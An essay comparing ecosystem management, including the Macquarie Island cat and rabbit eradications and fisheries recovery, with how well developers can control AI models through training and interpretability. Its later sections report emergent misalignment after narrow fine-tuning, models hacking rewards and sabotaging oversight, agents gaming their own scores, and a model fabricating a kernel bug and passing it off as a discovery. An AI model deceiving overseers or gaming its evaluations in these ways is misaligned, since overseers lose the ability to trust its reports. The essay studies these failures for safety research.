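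His result concerns predictions from rough knowledge, and better knowledge can sometimes give a definite answer. In the small model, a predator that harms both prey equally always lowers prey 1 as long as *a* is below 1, so a precise measurement of *a* would be unnecessary. However, a map of who eats whom is usually not enough. Berlow and colleagues (2004) report that ecologists have long considered such links of little use for predicting population changes unless their strengths are known. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, recommend working out every value that an interaction strength could take and how likely each one is. A manager could then estimate the probability that a species will decline, which would reflect the uncertainty better than a single forecast.

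The uncertainty in this example is also about how killing all the predators affects a species the manager did not target, rather than about the predators themselves.

### Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island lies roughly halfway between Australia and Antarctica. People brought cats there in about 1820 and rabbits in 1878. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island* recounts what followed. By 1960, grazing rabbits were doing great damage to the native vegetation. Managers introduced a rabbit flea in 1968 and, in 1978, the Myxoma virus, which the flea carries and which is deadly to rabbits. Rabbit numbers fell from a peak of 130,000 to about 20,000, and the vegetation recovered substantially within eight to ten years. The rabbit numbers are rough, since *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive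 output*, a later study of the island's albatrosses, puts the population at around 300,000 just before the virus arrived.

With fewer rabbits to hunt, the cats turned to seabirds. Managers began eradicating the cats in 1985 and killed the last one in 2000. Rabbit numbers then rose quickly. Dana Bergstrom and colleagues described the consequences in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009), using rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images. They argued that the cats had been limiting rabbit numbers and that removing the cats set off a trophic cascade, a change that passes from predators to prey and on to plants. Innovations Report's *While the cat's away* reports damage to nearly 40 percent of the island, with moderate to severe change on almost 20 percent.

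Other researchers, including a member of the Tasmanian parks service, disputed this explanation within months. In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the cats had gone just as the virus was running out. Supplies became irregular in 1999, and the manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000. Rangers used that batch over smaller and smaller areas until 2006, although it had expired in 2002. Bergstrom's statistical models treated the virus as either present or absent, so they could not reflect this decline.

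Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Cats had lived on the island for about 60 years when the rabbits arrived, yet the rabbits flourished. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, but 2,000 adult females could produce almost 40,000 young in a year. Dowding's group preferred an explanation that combined four causes: less virus, plentiful food after twenty years of regrowth, the loss of the cats, and variation in the climate. They noted that rabbit numbers were falling again by 2009 without cats or new virus.

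Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* that the first rabbits had arrived when seabirds were far more abundant, so the cats had plenty of other prey. They also reran their models with a better measure of the virus, the number of rabbits that rangers hit each year with virus-soaked pellets. They treated the expired virus of 2003 to 2006 as having almost no effect. The absence of cats was still associated with more rabbits, about 20,000 more with one set of population estimates and 40,000 more with another. The virus had a statistically significant effect only with the first set, and they called that effect small.

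"Small" is questionable here because the reply's figure for the virus is the effect of a single hit, and its chart of annual hits runs to 1,600. According to the model, about 500 fewer hits in a year would raise the rabbit population as much as removing the cats did. The reply therefore makes a good case that the cats mattered, but it doesn't exclude a large role for the virus. No model could fully separate the two effects, because the island lost both controls at nearly the same time. The later albatross study lists all four of Dowding's causes.

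The two groups also disagreed about whether managers should have foreseen the increase in rabbits. In the 1996 plan for removing the cats, managers recognised that rabbits might multiply and budgeted for the virus to keep them down. Dowding's group concluded that the managers had foreseen this risk but not the end of the virus supply. Bergstrom and colleagues answered that the plan gave the risk a single sentence, and that managers who took it seriously would have turned to other methods once they knew virus production was stopping. On either account, the managers understood that removing cats could increase rabbit numbers, but they had less control over the virus supply, on which the plan relied.

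Removing the cats also had benefits. An estimate from the 1970s was that they killed about 60,000 seabirds a year. In 2000, researchers confirmed that grey petrels were breeding on the island for the first time in more than 80 years. Bergstrom's group agreed that the cats had to be removed and said they were criticizing the side effects. Their first paper also mentioned further conservation work costing more than A$24 million, which many readers took to be the cost of the mistake. Dowding's group objected that managers had planned since 1991 to deal with the rabbits and rodents once suitable methods existed. They added that most of the money was for bait and transport, which would have cost about the same with cats still on the island.

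The managers then removed the rabbits, rats and mice together. According to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, an Australian research programme, people had once thought this impossible, but better methods made it feasible by the early 2000s. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) describes about five years of planning followed by three years of work. Aircraft spread poison bait, and hunters with trained dogs followed on the ground. The Invasive Species Council's *Island Rescue* records that managers also used a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease.

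The eradication had to be complete, because a few surviving rabbits or rats could have repopulated the island. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Pests eradicated from Macquarie Island* reports that after the main baiting in 2011, a team of 12 with 11 dogs spent 13 months searching all 12,785 hectares for survivors. The parks service declared success in April 2014, when nobody had detected any of the three species for two and a half years. Its own evaluation, quoted in ACAP's *The Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project gets formally assessed*, found that the project had finished a year early and around 20 percent under budget. Ten years later, the responsible Tasmanian and Australian ministers, Duigan and Plibersek (2024), described lush vegetation on once-barren slopes and the return of breeding petrels. Their anniversary statement is not a neutral survey, but it fits Dowding's prediction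 that the vegetation would recover once the rabbits were gone.

### How often management works

Macquarie is well known partly because of the damage that followed the removal of its cats, so it is weak evidence of how often such projects work. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) compiles 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Among completed attempts without later reinvasion, 1,081 of 1,227 succeeded, or 88 percent. The rate was 87 percent for cats, 91 percent for rabbits and hares, and 73 percent for mice. It was 82 percent on inhabited islands, where the work is more complicated.

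The true rate is probably somewhat lower because, as Spatz and colleagues acknowledge, people underreport failures. Counting the 167 attempts that ended in reinvasion as failures too would lower the success rate to about 78 percent. The successful rat eradications were also mostly on small islands, with a median area of about 10 hectares, less than a thousandth of Macquarie's.

This database counts an eradication attempt as a success if the target species disappears, whatever happens to the rest of the island, so the removal of Macquarie's cats was a success. Spatz and colleagues point to evidence that native species have repeatedly benefited from eradications, but the 88 percent figure measures how reliably managers can remove an animal, which Yodzis's result does not call into question.

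Invasive species are harder to remove on the mainland than on islands, because animals and seeds can keep arriving from neighbouring land. An Aeon essay by a philosopher of science calls the usual policy of stopping invasions and eradicating established invaders "costly and often ineffective". Its examples include pythons in Florida and weeds along American waterways, which local agencies fight with fire, herbicide and chainsaws in what it describes as a perpetual battle. Successful eradications on islands refute that judgement for islands, but they don't show that it is wrong for mainland areas such as Florida.

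Fishery managers can limit how much people catch at sea. Scientists estimate the size of a stock, meaning a distinct population of fish, and recommend how much people can catch. Regulators then set and enforce limits. Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, 2020) assembled data on stocks assessed this way, which make up about half of the reported global marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the proposed targets. They also found that in regions with less developed management, harvest rates were three times as high and fish were half as abundant.

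Countries that manage their fisheries well also tend to be richer and better governed, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of management. The order of events is more persuasive. According to the University of Washington, where Hilborn works, fishing pressure on the assessed stocks began to fall in the mid-1990s, and their average biomass (the total weight of fish) had started to rise by 2005. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020) adds that 78 percent of the fisheries an earlier study had classed as overfished in 2009 had since improved.

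How strong the recovery appears depends on the method of averaging. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, tried ten reasonable ways of combining the data, which differed, for example, in whether large stocks counted for more than small ones. Six of the ten showed that stocks had recovered on average. Up to 48 percent of stocks were still below their biomass targets in 2016, an improvement of only nine percentage points on the worst year, 2007. Overfishing fell further, from 59 percent of stocks in 1989 to at most 40 percent in 2016.

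The estimates may also be too optimistic. Edgar and colleagues (2024) compared earlier estimates of stock size with the most recent ones and concluded that assessment models overstate how sustainable fisheries are. Such errors can keep managers from seeing that a stock is overfished and that they should cut its quota.

Fish stocks are in worse shape overall, when the many that get little management are included. *Marine fisheries*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that the share of stocks within biologically sustainable levels fell from 90 percent in 1974 to 64.6 percent in 2019. This doesn't contradict Hilborn's finding, because fisheries that nobody manages properly are not failures of control. They are closer to Cox's warning that people tend to overuse a resource that nobody governs.

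Managers have a good record of changing the size of a single population when they can either eradicate it, as on an island, or ease a pressure that people were putting on it, as in a fishery, where managers restrict the boats and the fish stock rebuilds itself. It is therefore too strong to say that ecosystem control fails. Managers can predict less reliably what the same action will do to other species, and on Macquarie experts could not agree on what had caused the changes even after they happened.

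Neither the eradication database nor the fisheries data measures resilience, so neither tests Holling and Meffe's claim that holding an output steady makes a system fragile. A German forester midway through the first spruce crop could also have reported a population on target. The ecological record gives developers little reason to think they will miss the behaviour they measure and train for, but more reason to worry about what else will change.

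## How strongly gradient descent controls a model

Ecosystem managers often have to make a change before they know the size or even the direction of its effect. When developers train a model by gradient descent, software calculates both for every weight before it changes any of them. The power of this method is a large part of why some people expect AI to be easy to control.

### One step of training

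Developers first choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a batch of examples. In pretraining, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Each weight has a slope, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The gradient is the list of all these slopes. Training software then applies one rule:

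new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Suppose two weights equal 0.50, their slopes are 3 and −1, and the step size is 0.01. The first weight falls to 0.47, because raising it would raise the loss. The second rises to 0.51. A weight with a slope of zero doesn't change. The software then takes another batch, computes new slopes and repeats the step.

For a small enough step, the loss changes by about

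−(step size) × (sum of the squared slopes)

which here is −0.01 × (9 + 1), or −0.10. Squares are never negative, so the loss on that batch goes down unless every slope is already zero.

This guarantee doesn't cover anything the developer left out of the loss. Suppose the rate at which the model flatters people has slopes of 1 and 4 for the same two weights. The first weight fell by 0.03 and the second rose by 0.01, so the flattery rate rose by 0.01 (−0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 4). With slopes of 2 and 4, it would have fallen by 0.02. A developer who measures flattery can add it to the loss, and the guarantee then applies to the combined loss.

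Gradient descent gives developers much finer and faster control over a model than a park service has over an ecosystem. A park service's interventions act on whole populations, and removing the cats from Macquarie Island took 15 years. In Olmo 3's main pretraining run, each update took less than six seconds. Every update started with a new measurement of the error and adjusted each of the model's 32 billion weights individually.

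Gradient descent changes the weights precisely, but this doesn't give developers precise control of behaviour. They choose the loss and the examples, and have to accept whatever weights result.

Reinforcement learning uses the same rule with less detailed information. A model learning to imitate an example answer gets a correction from every token in it, but when a program scores the model's own attempt, a single number may be the only feedback on thousands of tokens, including many that did not affect the result.

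### The case for easy control

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes their essay at length and disputes much of it.

Pope and Belrose mainly compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents can offer role models, rewards and punishments, but they can't directly change a child's brain, and sometimes the child does the opposite of what they wanted. Most people still absorb the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. Pope and Belrose argue that if parents could observe and modify everything in the brain, an algorithm could calculate exactly which changes to the synapses would produce the behaviour they wanted. Developers can already make such calculations for a neural network. Pope and Belrose therefore call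 AI systems "white boxes", a label that others dispute.

Optimists also point out that developers can influence an AI in ways other than training. People influence each other mostly through what they say and show. Developers can do the same to a model with prompts, and they can try thousands without the model remembering any of them. They can also alter a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers do this routinely, though it would be a crime for an employer to put electrodes into an employee's brain to make them more devoted. These differences make research on controlling AI cheaper and faster than research on controlling people.

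On this view, even jailbreaks are a kind of control. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules, so a user who writes one has made the model do what the user wants. That seems right, but this kind of control doesn't help the developer, who wanted the model to refuse.

Pope and Belrose's boldest claim is that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would make the plan less likely, because it could repurpose the circuitry that supports the plan to directly improve performance.

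Under its update rule, gradient descent removes a plan only if weakening the plan would lower the loss. That would be true of a plan that uses capacity the model could otherwise use for its task. Critics describe a model that has an unwanted goal and understands that scoring well in training will help it reach that goal. Such a model would score well whatever its goal was, so changing the goal would not change the loss, and the gradient for the parameters that encode the goal would be close to zero. The two sides therefore disagree about how much a hidden plan would raise the loss during training, which can't be determined from the update rule alone.

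Byrnes objects to the comparison with children. He thinks most people turn out well because evolution gave them drives to fit in and to care about others, and that parents deserve little of the credit. He considers it almost as absurd to say that parents use crude tools to shape children into kind adults as to say that they use them to shape children into adults with four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of child-rearing is weak evidence of how well crude tools work, and it gives no reason to expect better tools to do better.

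Byrnes's more important objection is that Pope and Belrose draw their evidence from language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them. He expects the most powerful systems to be more like brains and to change their own weights as they think. A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so the argument about hidden plans evidently fails for at least one kind of learning system. Tests on a system that keeps learning would also go out of date as soon as it learned something new. Developers could let the system keep learning during the tests, but they could hardly reproduce years of experience in advance.

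Byrnes finds many of both the optimistic and the pessimistic claims plausible for systems trained much like current language models. He declines to say which he believes.

### Natural selection and selective breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares support their pessimism by comparing gradient descent to natural selection. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors reproduce, yet it produced people who use contraception. Similarly, they argue, an AI selected for good behaviour during training may want something else.

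Selective breeding is a closer comparison here too. A breeder chooses the animals' surroundings and which animals reproduce, much as a developer chooses the training data and the rewards. Dogs were selected for behaving well around people, not for reproducing as much as possible in any environment.

Gradient descent is far more efficient than breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful variations to appear and can then only choose among whole animals. Suppose someone tried to improve a model with 32 billion weights this way, by changing all the weights at random while moving them the same overall distance as one gradient step. The typical effect on the loss would be about 180,000 times smaller (the square root of 32 billion), and half of the changes would increase the loss. Breeders do better than this because they choose among many animals and recombine their genes, but they can't calculate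 which genes to change.

Language models have another advantage over dogs. A language model has already learned a great deal from its training text about what people want, while dogs are born with no concept of what people want from a companion. Fine-tuning only has to connect this knowledge to the model's behaviour. Critics answer that a model can know what people want without acting on it, and that the dispute is about whether training has made the connection everywhere or only in the situations it covered.

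The comparison with breeding removes one reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that developers will get what they intend. Breeders and developers both select on what they can observe, and several different animals or sets of weights may look equally good.

### What the training data leave open

A very small model can show how this happens. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a human rater will approve of an answer. It uses two features, *x*₁ for "the answer is correct" and *x*₂ for "the answer agrees with the user", each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its output is

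1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂))

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. In the training data the two features always occur together, and raters approved of 88 percent of the answers that had both. On these cases only the sum of the weights matters. Training brings it to 2, because 1/(1 + e^−2) is 0.88, but any two weights that add up to 2 have exactly the same loss.

| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Correct and agrees (all training cases) | Correct but disagrees | Wrong but agrees |
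|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The first version of the classifier has learned to favor correct answers, and the last has learned to favor flattery. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two versions. Once the weights add up to 2, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent stops.

The starting weights determine the result, however. With the usual loss for such a classifier, the slope for each weight on these cases is the current output minus 0.88. Both weights therefore always move by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), training from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), and training from (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2). All three starting points give an output of 0.50 on every training case, so a developer who looked only at outputs could not distinguish them.

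The training method also affects how the weights are split. Developers often add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for (1, 1) but 4 for (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the penalty favours an even split. A feature recorded with larger values also contributes more to the total. If the software recorded agreement as 3 instead of 1, training from (0, 0) would end with agreement contributing 1.8 to the total and correctness 0.2. A wrong answer that agreed with the user would then score 0.86, and a correct one that disagreed would score 0.55.

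In this example the developer can easily fix the problem by adding answers that are correct but unwelcome. If raters approve of 88 percent of those as well, the only solution left is (2, 0). But the developer has to realise that an answer can have one feature without the other. A language model responds to far more features than anyone has listed, and its developers can't include every combination in the training data.

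### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models sometimes generalise in ways that surprise their developers. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in models fine-tuned on data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about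 cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not give such answers. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

The worked example suggests why this might happen. The training examples of bad advice about cars fit both a model that is wrong only about cars and a model that plays a malicious character in every conversation. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the malicious character was already available in the model before fine-tuning. When they trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, broad misalignment appeared again. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they concluded that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The written reasoning of some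 of these models included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

The starting point also mattered in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on a version of the model without safety training, that version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. But with ordinary fine-tuning, safety training made no meaningful difference.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training, to look for models that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no convincing cases, but they tried the schedules on only one narrow dataset, and other changes to the training procedure might still work. They could partly predict how well a fine-tuned model would behave on a question from the internal activity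 that the question produced in the model before fine-tuning.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct intervention that did work. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input, that went with the misaligned character. When they removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent of 2,100 to none, and the answers became more coherent. When they added the same directions to the activations of a model that had not been fine-tuned, it became misaligned too.

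The researchers repeated the experiment after taking out the overlap between these directions and those for the model's normal behaviour as an assistant, and still got no misaligned answers. This suggests that the removal had not worked simply by disturbing that behaviour. Applying the same removal to the gradient instead of the activations had no effect, so even with the unwanted character identified, the result depended heavily on where in the training process they intervened.

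Most of these experiments used deliberately incorrect training data, so they provide little evidence about how often ordinary training has such effects. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data written by people. Broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, the result depended on the share of incorrect ones. The experiments do show that a model can change in areas its training data don't cover, and that a falling loss can't be used to detect this.

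### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Reward hacking can happen entirely within training, whereas emergent misalignment concerns what a model does outside it. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted, for example by writing a program that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists several related terms, including "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralisation". Goal misgeneralisation is worth distinguishing from reward hacking because it can occur even when every score in training was right.

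Suppose a model attempts a set of hard programming tasks honestly 99 percent of the time and passes the tests in a fifth of those attempts. In the other 1 percent it cheats and always passes. Its average score is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.208. Cheating scores 0.792 above that average, and an honest attempt scores 0.008 below it on average. Reinforcement learning makes attempts more likely when they score above the average, so cheating spreads, and does so faster as it becomes more common, at least until it makes up about half of all attempts. In a sense the developer has excellent control, since the model is learning exactly what the score rewards.

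A model that learns to cheat may also behave differently in other situations. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to hack rewards on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned as the models trained on bad advice did. This effect is narrower but arguably worse for control, because developers rely on oversight to find out when a model is gaming its score.

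### Repairing known failures

Developers are much better placed to fix a problem once they know what it is and can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures to repair, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

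The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on each failure in teams of five. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or to train on test questions.

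Chen and colleagues designed the score to avoid rewarding narrow fixes. They tested each failure on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them and takes the corresponding root. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore gets zero. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

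For all ten failures, the leading method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for more testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they did better on almost every failure in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise. Similarly, the small classifier learns the intended rule only if the training cases are varied enough to rule out the others.

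Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for their best ideas on seven of the ten failures, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method outperformed the people's ideas on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it.

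The deception results may also overstate how well the set-up works in general. In runs on sycophancy that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the complete set-up closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents hacking their own reward in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating.

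In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. After about 60 hours, the best solution scored 65 percent on a test covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, whereas one published training recipe for an open model used roughly 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

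These results are impressive for failures that someone has already described. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the other title describes the study's scope better because it includes "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues say that benchmarks only approximate how a model will behave in use, that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An agent has no score to improve if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

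*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the research on such problems consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. It warns that agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a model. The August study avoided this problem by choosing tasks with clear scores, so its success doesn't show that the problem is small.

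### Where control is strong

Bad behaviour in current models does not seem to be as persistent as Steinhardt feared it would be in complex systems. Wang and colleagues made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then completely suppressed the misalignment in their tests by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples, which did not need to concern ethics or safety. No ecosystem manager can undo damage so easily. The ease of repair is also slightly worrying, because later training may disturb the restored behaviour just as easily.

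Developers have the most control over behaviour that they can score correctly on inputs similar to those in training. They also have a good deal of control over a failure on other kinds of input, once they have found it and can test for it in several different forms. Their control is weakest where several kinds of behaviour fit the training data equally well and nobody has thought to test which one the model learned. The outcome then depends largely on what the model was like before the training and on details of the training method, and the developer may not know that other outcomes were possible. The developer needs to find out what the model has learned, because more computing power or a better step size would not solve this problem.

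## Inspecting a network and surveying an ecosystem

A developer who wants to know what a model has learned can look inside it. Every weight is in a file, and software can record the activations while the model runs. Nobody can do this with a forest, and people often cite this difference as a reason the ecological warning doesn't apply to AI.

A system can be called "inspectable" because people can read all its variables, understand the readings, or use that understanding to predict what the system will do in new conditions. Avoiding unpleasant surprises depends mainly on prediction, and reading and understanding help only so far as they lead to it. Ecologists and AI developers differ in which of the three they do well.

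### What a survey misses

Ecologists cannot read most of their variables. They sample, and they often fail to detect animals that are there. Suppose a frog species lives in a pond, and on each visit a surveyor has a 0.3 chance of seeing or hearing it. If the visits are independent, the chance that three visits all miss it is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34 percent. The surveyor would need nine visits to bring this below 5 percent.

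If frogs live in 60 of a district's 100 ponds and each visit to an occupied pond has a 0.3 chance of detecting them, three visits to each pond will find them in only about 39. Missed animals can also make management appear to have had an effect. Suppose the frogs stay where they are but the reeds grow thicker, so the chance of detecting them on a visit falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Three visits would then find frogs in 66 percent of the occupied ponds instead of 88 percent, and the survey would show a decline of a quarter.

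Ecologists can estimate how much they are missing by comparing repeated visits to the same place. If *p* is the chance of detection on one visit, then after three visits

(ponds with two detections) ÷ (ponds with one detection) ≈ *p*/(1 − *p*)

In the district with 60 occupied ponds, about 11 will have two detections and 26 will have one. The ratio is 0.42, which gives a *p* of about 0.3, and the surveyor can correct the 39 ponds to roughly 60. This assumes that frogs are about as easy to detect in the missed ponds as in the others. If some ponds hold frogs that never call and always hide, the corrected figure will still be too low, and the surveyor won't be able to tell from the data.

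The data ecologists manage to collect are fairly easy to understand. A rabbit count tracks the number of rabbits, and ecologists know that cats kill rabbits. Predicting how an ecosystem will change is much harder, as the removal of cats from Macquarie Island showed.

Neural networks present nearly the opposite problem from ecosystems. Developers can read every variable in a network exactly, as often as they like, but a weight of 0.47 doesn't represent anything in particular.

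### The dispute over "white boxes"

Pope and Belrose's description of AI systems as "white boxes" caused an argument, partly over which kind of access they meant. Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that there is a "huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. He counted access to the weights as a reason for hope, but thought that hope was undermined by the slow progress of interpretability, research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity.

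Soares also worried about the order of discoveries. He expected people who studied a model's internals to notice wasteful parts of its design, and so learn to make it more capable, before they learned to make it safe.

Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the label, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope and Belrose meant that optimising a system with access to its internals gives better control over it than optimising it without that access, even if the person doing so has no idea how the system works.

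That claim is coherent, but it is about the strength of training and leaves open how well developers understand what they have trained.

Byrnes, tired of the argument over "white box" and "black box", pointed out that different fields use the terms differently. He asked everyone to drop them and agree on two facts instead. First, developers can view all of a language model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights, whereas even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time. Second, if a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't output "banana".

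He contrasted this with an aeroplane, whose designers could probably explain an odd behaviour fairly quickly. He didn't think either fact was enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. His 2023 guess of "decades" now looks too long for some behaviour, because researchers can sometimes identify the concepts a model is using before it writes a word.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method for doing this, the Jacobian lens, and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

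A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix *W* turns *h* into a score for every possible next token. Applying *W* to *h* at an earlier layer often gives nonsense, because layers can represent information differently.

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a translation between an earlier layer and the last one. They calculated how a small change to *h* at the earlier layer would change the final list, both for the same token and for all later ones. The result is a table of slopes called a Jacobian. They averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gave one matrix *J* for each layer. Apart from some rescaling, the lens is then

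scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

The highest-scoring words are those that this internal state would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to mention oranges from whatever the model is doing with oranges in a particular prompt.

In one demonstration, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through, "orange" was the top word in the lens across a range of layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the lens at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

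A reading like this might be a by-product that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing the internal state. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with a rugby component of equal size, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

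They then split the model's internal representation of each concept into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. The lens therefore picks out a small part of the activity that largely determines what the model can report. This part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations as a whole.

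The part that the lens cannot read also contributes to the model's output. When the researchers suppressed the part it can read, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens also showed signs of deception before the model's own text did. The model had looked for a bug in an operating-system kernel, failed to find one, and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. At the moment it changed course, "panic" appeared in the lens, followed by "fake" as the model wrote the word "add".

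Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the model to predict that, if a model's silent reasoning runs through words it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change its behavior even without an interruption. They took unfinished tasks, added a request to pause and reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on the reflections that followed. Then they tested it without asking for any reflection.

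In one test, researchers gave the model 27 long transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a bug, and asked it for a progress report. A score of 0 meant the report admitted the fabrication, and 1 meant it presented the bug as real. The average fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. When the researchers removed the ethics-related words that training had added to the model's internal activity, the average rose back to 0.22. In a second test, where the model had hidden instructions to deceive a user, the average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 after training, and removing such words raised it only to 0.23.

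The researchers predicted from a model's internals how a new kind of training would affect behaviour they had not trained directly, which is the kind of prediction that matters for control. They do not know how far the technique generalises, and the second test suggests that part of the change happened somewhere they did not examine.

### When a method finds nothing

Finding "fake" in the lens is a bit like hearing a frog at a pond, in that both are good evidence that something is there. Finding nothing is informative only if the surveyor knows how often the method misses, and interpretability researchers seldom know this.

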